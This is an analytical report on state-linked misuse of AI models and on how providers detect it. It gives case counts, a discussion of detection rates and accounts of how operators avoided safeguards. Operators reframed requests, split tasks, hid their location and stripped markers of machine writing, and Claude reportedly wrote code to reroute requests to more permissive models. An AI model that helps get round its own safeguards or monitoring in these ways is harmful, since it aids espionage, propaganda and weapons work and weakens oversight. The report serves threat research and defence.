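The operation in the Central African Republic got the highest rating because it had a radio station that broadcast its material daily. Anthropic connects its operator to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group and apparently came under Russia's foreign intelligence service in 2023. Claude wrote scripts and staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted to do to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

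Having an existing audience seems to have mattered more than using AI. The clearest evidence comes from Fish Food, where one prompt produced seven tweets and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain such a large gap because the tweets all came from the same prompt.

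### Military research

Anthropic believes a defence researcher built the Chinese targeting software, GTG-17002. Account data and content flagged by its safeguards linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic doesn't say how confident it is or whether anyone ordered the project.

With Claude's help, the researcher built about 16 modules and produced 12 versions of the software. It estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them, then ranked the targets and assigned jamming flights over a campaign of several days. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles.

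Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case, although it says users in its weapons cases generally split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. The software was a simulation, and Anthropic does not claim the Chinese military adopted it. But the detailed scenario suggests the researcher had a real campaign in mind, and the connection to a model on an internal network means some of the work could probably continue after the ban.

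Claude helped an Iranian user, GTG-30005, write a program that compiled public information into handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. The handbooks drew on ship and aircraft transponder data, websites that exposed naval movements, and satellite image searches. They listed American personnel named in captions to public military photographs. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in satellite terminals and other equipment used on ships.

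Each of these facts was already public, so AI helped mainly by collecting and combining them. Anthropic does not say when the user did this work or whether anyone used the handbooks in an attack. It calls the user "Iran-nexus" but does not name an agency. The best evidence of a government customer is that the same account was writing software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with interception of mobile phone identifiers. The user may therefore have been a software contractor with several state clients.

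Two other cases involved people who wrote documents for the defence sector. Anthropic judges that the user drafting papers for an anti-torpedo weapon was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the navy. This user had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages, criticise it as a hostile reviewer would, and revise it. The Russian procurement manager, who said they worked at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to look for German-made magnetometers through a Chinese distributor. In briefings for a director, the manager described such purchases as a way around European trade controls. Some orders cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers, but Anthropic could not confirm the end customer for others.

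Anthropic did not attribute all its weapons cases to governments. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic does not say whom the group worked for, but the Houthi movement controls much of northern Yemen, so a connection is likely, though unproven. Claude blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

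The Russian drone team, GTG-27005, is the case Anthropic most clearly separates from the state. The team was developing a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It trained the recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine and loaded some of its code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight tests. Anthropic found ties between the team and a regional university with a research centre linked to the Russian Academy of Sciences. But eight of the team's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that these were private developers who also took on military projects.

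## How many cases are there, and what rate of detection do they imply?

AI companies reported at least 59 state-linked operations on hosted models between February 2024 and October 2026. They tied the operators to a government firmly in 21 of these cases and tentatively in the other 38. These figures don't give a rate of detection, because nobody knows how many state-linked operators used the models without being noticed.

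### Counting rules

Each entry in the table below is one case as the company presents it, however many accounts it involved. One operator can run many accounts, and many people can share one account. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic found a reseller using a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

An attribution counts as firm if the company says outright, or with high confidence, that the operators worked in or for a government body or belonged to a known state group. Anything weaker counts as tentative, including cases where an operation came from a country and served its government's aims but the company couldn't name the sponsor. This standard is generous because it includes Fish Food and the International Burke Institute, which may have had no state sponsor.

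The table leaves out operations the company judged to be private, such as the Russian drone team, and operations in which it found no government involvement, such as the Kenyan political campaign. It also leaves out the rocket builders in Yemen, whom Anthropic doesn't connect to any authority, and hackers who used an unknown AI model, such as North Korea's APT45.

A group counts once, even if two companies describe it or it comes back after a ban. North Korean job fraud, which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported, is a single case, and it has its own row because it fits none of the other categories. "Surveillance" includes other intelligence-gathering on people, and "weapons" includes military research and procurement.

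| Published | Provider | Kind | Firm attribution | Tentative attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI, with Microsoft | Hacking | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon, Forest Blizzard, Crimson Sandstorm, Emerald Sleet | None |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Hacking | None | SweetSpecter, CyberAv3ngers, STORM-0817 |
| August–October 2024 | OpenAI | Propaganda | None | STORM-2035, Stop News |
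| February–October 2025 | OpenAI | Hacking | Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda (one case) | Accounts resembling Emerald Sleet and Sapphire Sleet (one case), Korean-language operators, UTA0388 |
| February–October 2025 | OpenAI | Propaganda | None | Sponsored Discontent, Sneer Review, Uncle Spam, Helgoland Bite, Nine—emdash Line |
| February–October 2025 | OpenAI | Surveillance | None | Peer Review, VAGue Focus, Chinese users who seemed to work for government bodies (one case) |
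| February–August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Job fraud | North Korean IT workers | None |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Hacking | GTG-1002 | None |
| February–October 2026 | OpenAI | Propaganda | None | Cyber special operations, Fish Food, Data Center Bandwagon, Tech and Tariffs, International Burke Institute, Social Research Center, Bogus Bylines |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Hacking | None | GTG-20006, GTG-10007, GTG-30004, GTG-30006 |
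| September 2026 | Anthropic | Propaganda | GTG-04001, GTG-24015, GTG-34001, GTG-84002 | None |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Surveillance | GTG-14021, GTG-34007, GTG-50027 | GTG-14010, GTG-14020, GTG-14022 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Weapons | None | GTG-17001, GTG-17002, GTG-17003, GTG-27006, GTG-30005 |
| February–September 2026 | Google | Hacking | APT27, APT31, APT42, Temp.HEX, UNC795, UNC2970 | Probable APT41, UNC2814, an unnamed China-linked group |

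Hacking accounts for 26 of the entries, propaganda for 18, surveillance for nine, weapons for five and job fraud for one. Half of the hacking attributions are firm, but only four of the propaganda ones are. Anthropic reported all four, and OpenAI's 14 propaganda cases are all tentative. Some of this difference comes from the evidence, because Anthropic's Iranian users named their own employers. OpenAI also tends to name only a likely country of origin, while Anthropic more often names an institution.

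Other reasonable counting rules would change the total. Anthropic describes GTG-24015 as four operations, GTG-34001 and GTG-14021 as three each, and GTG-34007 as two units. Counting these separately would add eight. The unnamed group in Google's row may be one of the others under a different description, in which case the total would fall by one.

The largest uncertainty comes from Google's January 2025 study, which found at least 39 Iranian, Chinese and North Korean groups using Gemini. The table omits them because the country totals don't show which of the groups reappear in later reports or under names used by other companies. Adding them all would bring the total to 98.

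The number of entries rises from 10 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, but this is weak evidence that state use of AI grew at that pace. More than half of the 2026 entries come from one Anthropic report, the company's first general threat report in ten months. If the count included Google's 39 groups, 2025 would have the most cases.

### The cases of October 2026

OpenAI published the two newest entries on 8 October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, a Russian campaign ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. The people it hired apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

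KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the same operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who support Bandera. OpenAI rated the campaign category 5 on the six-point Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given.

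The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and some claims in those reports were false. They also asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. OpenAI treated all this as one campaign and could not corroborate every claim. A count based on the operators' reports would therefore have been too high.

In the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, the users invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client.

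### What the companies' own totals cover

On 7 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024. This figure covers all kinds of misuse, including scams and ordinary crime. The table has 23 entries for OpenAI up to that date, so state-linked operations probably made up about half of the networks it had reported. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may count a returning network twice or divide cases differently than the table does.

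The total also leaves out any network that OpenAI banned without publishing the case, because it counts only networks "disrupted and reported." The number of networks banned could therefore be far higher.

A year later, OpenAI had studied 30 influence operations since early 2024, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for the number. The table has 14 propaganda operations reported by OpenAI. Some of the others were commercial or domestic campaigns, but the table probably misses some state-linked ones, especially from the first half of 2024. The total of 59 is therefore a minimum.

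Anthropic has not published a comparable running total. Its September 2026 report gives GTG numbers to 39 new groups, of which 19 appear in the table. The other 20 include criminals, advertising firms, political activists and Chinese AI companies accused of copying Claude's abilities.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, has a much larger sample. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's threat intelligence team had found the accounts. The researchers included only the banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to analyse, and they don't say how many they left out.

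They summarized what each account had done, picked out the hacking techniques, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 broad aims, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflected the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 reflected how much the model could help with the harm, and up to 30 reflected the actual or potential damage. Claude graded users' technical skill from their prompts and tools, and Anthropic's classifiers supplied part of the damage score.

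Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. Malware development was involved in 560 accounts (67 per cent), while only 54 (6.5 per cent) involved using Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second.

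Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also found that ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that runs a whole attack. GTG-1002, the Claude Code espionage campaign, got the maximum score of 100, but its 30 techniques resembled those of dozens of medium-risk users, so studying techniques alone would not have shown what made it unusual.

The study is less useful for counting state operators. It anonymises its data and doesn't report how many of the 832 accounts had links to a government. It also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although GTG-1002 alone spread its work across many accounts, so the number of people or groups behind the 832 accounts could be much smaller.

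How the researchers chose accounts could also distort the results. A user who made a few harmless-looking requests would leave too little detail to analyse, so the sample probably underrepresents operators who split up their work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may also choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

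Most importantly, Anthropic had already banned every account in the sample, so the study can compare banned users only with one another, not with users Anthropic failed to notice.

### The missing denominator

The detection rate is the number of state-linked operations the companies caught divided by the total number that used hosted models. The table gives a rough count of those caught but no figure for the total. The published cases are therefore compatible with a rate of 98 per cent if 60 operations used hosted models, about 10 per cent if 600 did, and about 1 per cent if 6,000 did.

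One figure published by Anthropic comes from something closer to a systematic search. In its chapter on biology, the company reports that it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. The chapter describes only five cases in detail, which suggests that published cases can be a small part of the state-linked use a company finds when it looks. The people involved were scientists, so the figure doesn't measure how many hackers or propagandists use Claude.

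It can also be unclear who counts as a user. Anthropic accuses two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of one person's movements. Requests through DeepSeek included work on data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry, and on a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. If Anthropic is right, these customers were using Claude without knowing it. They are not in the table because Anthropic found them while investigating the two companies, which are its competitors.

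A detection rate also needs a time limit. GTG-1002 and Salmon Typhoon each count as one detection, although Anthropic apparently caught the first within weeks and OpenAI may have taken many months to ban the second. Without a time limit, a provider that caught every operator only after a year of access would have a detection rate of 100%.

A company could measure its own detection rate by paying outside testers to behave like state operators and recording how many it caught and how quickly, though this would only test its monitoring against behaviour the testers thought to imitate. It could also investigate a random sample of accounts in depth, including accounts it had not flagged, but state operators are probably such a small share of users that the sample would have to be very large. None of the reports behind the table includes either kind of test.

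### Differences in what companies publish

All the entries in the table come from reports by OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and the companies choose their cases differently. Microsoft picked representative examples, while Anthropic picks its most notable cases. OpenAI reports individual cases several times a year but often leaves out the number of accounts, as it did in October 2026. Google names many hacking groups and usually describes each in a few lines.

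The table has 30 entries involving OpenAI, 21 involving Anthropic and nine involving Google, with the North Korean job fraud counted for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could have more entries because it has more such users, looks harder for them or publishes more of what it finds, so these numbers don't show which company is best at catching state operators. Google has the fewest entries, yet its January 2025 study counted more groups than any other report.

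None of the entries comes from xAI, Meta, Mistral or a Chinese provider. Meta has published reports on covert campaigns for years, but they cover its social networks, not private use of its open-weight Llama models. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese providers seem to have published no comparable series of reports. They may still ban state-linked users without announcing it, so the lack of reports is not evidence that such users avoid their models.

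A Chinese provider may also have no reason to treat a Chinese police force's use of its models as misuse. The same applies to American companies and the American government, which is a legitimate customer. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so an official there breaks its rules by opening an account. This helps explain why most of the operations in the table come from those countries. The record would contain few American or European operations even if many existed.

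### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of a population they cannot count directly. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish. Researchers also use the method to estimate hidden human populations by comparing two incomplete lists.

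It is tempting to do the same with AI companies' reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company lists 20 state hacking groups and another lists 15, and that five groups appear on both lists. The first company has found five of the second company's 15 groups, or a third. If that third is typical, the first company's 20 groups are a third of the total, which is therefore 60:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

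The two companies together have found 30 different groups (20 + 15 − 5), which is half of the estimated 60. This would be a real detection rate only if the companies recognise when they have found the same group, they find groups independently, and every group has a similar chance of appearing on each list. The next table shows how the estimate changes when these assumptions fail.

| Invented situation | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate |
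|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Two of the five matches go unnoticed because the names differ | 20 | 15 | 3 | 100 |
| The first company tips off the second about five more groups | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Another 60 groups use only models on their own computers | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60, although the true total is 120 |

The companies name operations differently, so a comparison of their lists is likely to miss matches. OpenAI connected A2Z with an operation on Claude only after Anthropic published details of that operation. If Anthropic had published less, the comparison would have treated the two as separate operations. Missing even one match can change the estimate a good deal because there are so few.

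Tips between companies push the estimate the other way. The clearest example is from February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed the same five groups. The formula would give 5 × 5 / 5 = 5, implying that they had found every state hacking group on OpenAI's models. But Microsoft's data had led OpenAI to the accounts, so the lists were bound to match. OpenAI reported three more hacking groups that October.

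Bans can also increase the overlap, because an operator who loses access to ChatGPT may move to Claude, where a second company could catch them. A group that uses only Gemini cannot appear on OpenAI's list, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate larger. If two lists have no groups in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Groups that never use a hosted model cannot appear on either list, so even a perfect comparison of two providers' lists would leave them out. They don't belong in the denominator of a provider's own detection rate, because the provider had no opportunity to catch them, but any estimate of how many state hackers use AI should include them.

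## What gave the caught operators away?

An operator's mistakes can help a provider notice an operation or work out who is behind it. The best-known mistakes, such as Iranian propagandists naming their own institutions, seem to have helped mainly to identify the operators. Much less is known about how providers notice operations, because companies seldom say what made them look at an account.

### What first drew attention

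Three OpenAI reports (June 2025, February 2026 and June 2026) and one Anthropic report (September 2026) describe 32 state-linked operations in detail. Two of the 32, No Bell and Silver Lining Playbook, are not among the 59 operations counted earlier, so the minimum total rises to 61. The table sorts the 32 by detection trigger, the first thing that drew attention to each one.

| Detection trigger | Operations | Number |
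|---|---|---|
| A tip from outside | Uncle Spam, No Bell, GTG-04001 | 3 |
| The company's own "detections" or "investigations" | GTG-24015, GTG-34001, GTG-84002, GTG-17001, GTG-17002 | 5 |
| Perhaps a link to a known operator, though the company may have found the link later | Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda (one case), the return of STORM-2035 | 2 |
| No trigger given | Nine of OpenAI's cases and 13 of Anthropic's | 22 |

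OpenAI's June 2026 report is the only one of the four that doesn't say what led to detection in any case, but it covers just two operations. In its chapter on influence operations, Anthropic promises to explain how it found each case, and does so at least briefly for all nine. Its chapters on hacking and surveillance give no such explanation for any of the eleven state-linked cases. The missing explanations therefore reflect what Anthropic chose to publish, and don't show whether its own monitoring or an outside tip came first.

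There is little detail about detection even for the five cases in the second row. Anthropic says it detected the work on the anti-torpedo weapon and the Chinese targeting software through "internal investigations into suspected weapons development", but doesn't explain what made it suspicious.

Outsiders provided the lead in at least 13 state-linked cases, counting the three in the table. Microsoft's tracking led OpenAI to the five hacking groups of February 2024 and to STORM-2035 that August, and tips led to four more hacking cases in 2024 and early 2025. Companies say they found six cases themselves, the five in the table and the Claude Code campaign of 2025, which an automated system flagged. The true split could be quite different, because companies have good reason to credit partners but little reason to reveal their detection methods to the people they are trying to catch.

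In the Central African Republic case, GTG-04001, the tip came from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, outside investigators who follow the Russian mercenary group. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the operation's radio station in 2017. Anthropic says the investigators' work helped start its internal review and independently confirmed who the people in the network were.

The operator tried to disguise the work by telling Claude to remove phrasing that marks a text as machine-written, and most of the output looked like the work of a local journalist. Claude refused to name real people as militants for them, but Anthropic doesn't say that this alerted anyone. As far as its account goes, a connection to a station that outsiders were already investigating exposed the operator.

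A tip from Meta led OpenAI to No Bell, a ChatGPT account that probably belonged to someone in Russia. Its user wrote articles that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. African news sites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The user sometimes asked for text without em dashes to hide that a model had written it. In one published article, somebody had deleted the em dashes and left a sentence garbled.

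OpenAI doesn't say what Meta had noticed. But some of the same user's work appeared on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets, and Facebook's settings showed that people in Russia and Ukraine ran a few of them. Unlike a social network, which can check who runs a page, an AI company sees only the request for an article.

### What the operators told the model

In five of the 32 cases, a user told the model who employed them or what their job was. Staff of the three Iranian propaganda institutions did so repeatedly, although they had disguised their location to access Claude. In the other four cases, the users described themselves as an information security officer for the Chinese state, an editor of an internal defence publication, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and an employee of the Chinese Propaganda Department.

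Paperwork exposed operators more often. In at least 13 cases, users had the model read, write or edit documents meant for colleagues, superiors or clients. These included staff contracts, status reports, daily briefings and, in one Chinese state security bureau, a manual on how to use AI for surveillance.

The paperwork that exposed operators was often their reason for using the model. An official who wants a briefing in the ministry's format has to supply the format, and an officer who wants help with a monthly report has to paste it in. Not all of this was carelessness, since an operator could avoid such exposure only by giving up much of the benefit. OpenAI made a similar point about the job fraud linked to North Korea, saying that using AI at every stage probably made the operators more efficient but also let investigators see their whole workflow.

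Some operators hid carefully from everyone except the AI provider. The team behind Data Center Bandwagon, the Chinese campaign about electricity prices, had studied how Facebook recommends posts and handles complaints. It planned to keep backup accounts and separate its activities so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. OpenAI knows this because the operators used ChatGPT to edit work reports on the subject and uploaded another report setting out their strategy.

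The Emirati operation, GTG-84002, made the same kind of mistake. In internal reports, its operators called the apparent independence of their fake accounts the operation's "greatest strategic asset", and in their instructions to Claude they named senior officials as the intended readers. These operators seem to have treated social networks as adversaries but the model as a colleague or office software.

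### Detection and attribution

None of these disclosures shows what led a company to look at the accounts. In the Iranian case, Anthropic says it found the accounts through internal investigations, and it cites the users' remarks, the branded documents and public sources as evidence of which institutions they belonged to. If the users had not revealed their employers, Anthropic might still have banned them for using Claude from a blocked country to plan covert propaganda, but it would have had more trouble linking them to the state.

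The order of events is clearer for Sneer Review. OpenAI says it detected the accounts producing social media posts in bulk, and found the internal performance review "over the course of our investigation". The review is one of the most quoted blunders in OpenAI's reports, but OpenAI found it after it already suspected the accounts.

The operators of VAGue Focus, who posed as consultants in Turkey, left the Chinese characters for "contact us" in a menu on their English-language website. The slip was evidence of where they came from, but OpenAI doesn't say that this is how it found their accounts.

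In a similar case, Silver Lining Playbook, users drafted emails from a Hong Kong consultancy inviting American state officials and policy analysts to well-paid consultations, and asked how to install face-swapping software. They connected through VPNs (private networks that disguise a user's location), but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They also kept mainland office hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China, but that doesn't identify an agency.

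A mistake can also lead directly to detection. SweetSpecter exposed its ChatGPT accounts by reusing the servers behind its phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. Google has said that operational security failures by state hackers using Gemini helped it act against their wider campaigns, but it has not said that those failures first exposed the hackers.

In one case outside the 32, described in Anthropic's chapter on biology, a user's disclosure helped start an investigation. In May 2026 an automated classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so Anthropic could have stopped there. It investigated further because the application also said that the work would take place at a military research institute. The applicant could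 hardly have left this out, since a funding body needs to know where the research will happen.

A provider that detects and bans an operator without learning who they work for has no state-linked case to report. Operators who reveal more about themselves are therefore probably overrepresented among the published cases, even if providers catch those who reveal little just as often.

### Careful operators who still lost their accounts

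Operators who took more trouble to hide also got caught. The most disciplined of them may not have been working for a state. OpenAI named the case ScopeCreep, after the malware that a Russian speaker was hiding in a fake version of a tool for video gamers. The user opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another.

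OpenAI says its large-scale system for detecting cyber abuse caught this activity even though no account had much history for a reviewer to judge. It doesn't say how, but the content was probably enough to raise suspicion, since several conversations were about switching off antivirus protection or reporting new victims. When the malware crashed, the user pasted in error messages and code, which revealed details of the malware's control servers.

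State-linked operators have used less extreme versions of the same approach. The group behind the Claude Code campaign spread its work across many accounts and disguised the origin of its traffic, but Anthropic detected it about two weeks after the first hostile activity it could confirm. GTG-30006, an Iranian hacking group, used 16 free accounts and got some requests past Claude, but Anthropic eventually found all 16 accounts.

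The tools operators use to hide can also link their accounts. Two of the three Chinese police and security operations in GTG-14021 reached Claude through the same commercial VPN server. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to link a second group of accounts to GTG-14022, the contractor that monitored press coverage for Chinese officials. In one of the biology cases, the operators logged in through the same proxies (machines that relay traffic) as a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

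Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so operators there must disguise their location to use it. When the company sees signs that someone is using an account from one of these countries, it can require them to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. An operator in a country where Claude is available would not face this test.

Operators can also leave evidence when they try to correct an old mistake. Meta reported in 2022 that the people behind Uncle Spam tended to post during Chinese working hours, when most Americans were asleep. The operators later asked ChatGPT for the best times to post to an American audience, and OpenAI thought they might be responding to Meta's report.

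Stolen access hides an operator better than any of these methods, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. No published state-linked case clearly depended on it, but a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in 2026 used only stolen keys for a month. The activist's software mixed the requests with the real customers' traffic. Anthropic still found the campaign, but only after the activist had broken into at least 14 organisations.

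### How long the operators had

The companies rarely publish both a start date and a ban date. Anthropic doesn't give both for any of the 19 state-linked cases in its September report. Readers can work out a few limits on these dates from other details. For example, the report covers only activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | What the dates show | What the operators had done by then |
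|---|---|---|
| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Use of OpenAI's models lasted throughout 2023 | Research and translation |
| GTG-1002, the Claude Code campaign (China) | Detection about two weeks after the first confirmed hostile activity | Broken into several organisations |
| Cyber special operations (China) | Account still in use about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign | Launched the campaign without ChatGPT |
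| GTG-10007 (China) | Access for at least a month | Found more than a dozen possible software flaws and broken into three organisations |
| GTG-24015 (Russia) | Ban at least two months after Moldova's election of September 2025 | Published and broadcast material in state media |
| GTG-27005, private drone team (Russia) | At most about three and a half months from the start of work in mid-May 2026 | Loaded code onto circuit boards |

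The limit for GTG-24015 assumes that the former Sputnik editor was already using Claude when they spread false claims about Moldova's president before the vote. If so, the ban came far too late to affect the election.

Where dates are missing, the amount of work gives a rough idea of how long an operator had before being caught. The Emirati user gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The Chinese researcher's targeting software went through 12 versions. The consultant in Mali helped build a nationwide surveillance system, which was in use when Anthropic closed the account. None of this could have happened in a day or two, and some of it probably took months.

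Anthropic says it often stops influence operations before they get going. It did so more often with private and domestic operations than with government ones. Of the five influence cases that Anthropic did not tie to a state, four reached only category 1 or 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Anthropic rated three of the four state-linked cases, and all three reached category 3 or 4. The fourth, GTG-24015, had already broadcast material. States may have had a head start, since they owned radio stations, news agencies and Telegram channels before they began using Claude.

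OpenAI caught Sneer Review at what it judged to be an early stage, when neither of the operation's Facebook pages had any followers. ScopeCreep's malware also seemed to be at an early stage, although copies were probably already circulating.

### What got past the safeguards

Before a company bans an account, the model may refuse a request or a classifier may block it. These safeguards often failed to stop state-linked users for long. Anthropic admits this most clearly in the case of GTG-14021, the Chinese police and security accounts, where it says its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". One user got past a refusal by prompting Claude again, and another used Claude for many sessions without any intervention.

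Other operators got what they wanted by describing the work differently. When Claude objected to grading radio staff by political loyalty, the Russian operator in the Central African Republic gave the criteria neutral names and kept the grading. GTG-30006 had more success after it split its work into smaller pieces, and the Iranian surveillance units got more help with software than with explicit profiling.

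ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the user did not lose the account as a result. According to OpenAI, the same user returned about two weeks later and asked for help with a status report on the campaign.

A refusal stops a request but doesn't necessarily alert a human investigator. The companies could not investigate every refusal, because models also refuse many harmless users. Recognising the few refusals that matter is harder, but the chikungunya case shows that it is possible. Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application in May 2026, and by the end of the month the company had investigated, banned the accounts behind the reseller platform that the researchers were using, and warned other AI companies and governments.

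The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days. Within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic says Claude wrote much of the code for this change, after the operator described the task as a way to deal with a model that refused too often.

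## Which state operators did the AI companies miss, or have no way to see?

Security firms, governments and journalists have also found state-linked hackers using AI, sometimes before the company whose model the hackers used had publicly mentioned them. The company may still have detected them and banned their accounts without publishing the case, or it may publish later. Anthropic's latest general report ends in August 2026, and several of the cases below date from that autumn. Other hackers ran a model on a private computer, where no AI company could have seen their requests.

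Providers sometimes report a group after an outside firm has found it. According to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, the security firm Volexity noticed in the summer of 2025 that China-backed hackers were using language models to choose targets, draft phishing emails and write malware. The hackers were probably UTA0388, whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI described that October.

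### Malware that queried a model on Hugging Face

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, received reports that people posing as ministry officials were sending suspicious emails from hijacked accounts to government bodies. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attached archive contained malware that CERT-UA called LAMEHUG. One version's file name advertised an "uncensored" AI generator. CERT-UA published its findings a week later and linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard.

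LAMEHUG contained plain-language descriptions of what it should do on a victim's computer. It sent these to a language model and used the commands that came back, which were for surveying the computer, stealing data and changing the system. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, calls it the first known malware to build a language model into an attack in this way.

The model was a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the malware reached it through Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and lets programs query them over the internet. So Hugging Face could have seen the requests, but Alibaba probably could not.

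CERT-UA found the malware through the emails. There is no public sign that Hugging Face had noticed it, or of what the company did afterwards. The requests would have been hard to pick out, because an IT administrator might also want commands that list a computer's hardware or copy its documents. They also probably came from Ukrainian government offices, since the malware was running on the victims' machines. Security Affairs' *LameHug* (2025) notes that the descriptions were fixed in the program, so every computer infected with the same version would have sent the same wording. That repetition might have been a clue, but a small campaign would have produced few such requests.

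The attribution is harder to judge because CERT-UA gave no reasons for it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out. Google reported in November 2025 that hackers linked to the Russian government had used an AI model in this way against Ukraine. This supports the attribution if Google was describing the same malware and had its own evidence.

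APT28 lost its OpenAI accounts in February 2024 but, if CERT-UA is right, was using another developer's model on another company's servers seventeen months later. People on the victims' side discovered this.

### Artex

Artex is a free program that uses AI agents to break into computer networks. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents choose and run the commands with little further help. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that a developer called "Autumn-27" released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August and identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The developer said it was meant for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October after reports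 of abuse. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version is also circulating.

In its alert of 13 November, the FBI said that various hackers had used Artex since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and defence companies. Some of the hackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Artex has no language model of its own, but it can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok, Kimi and others. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers examined, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their balance of capability and low cost, and to their "lack of observable guardrails" when a user describes the work as penetration testing. The Flash models are open-weight, so an attacker can pay a host to run them or run them privately.

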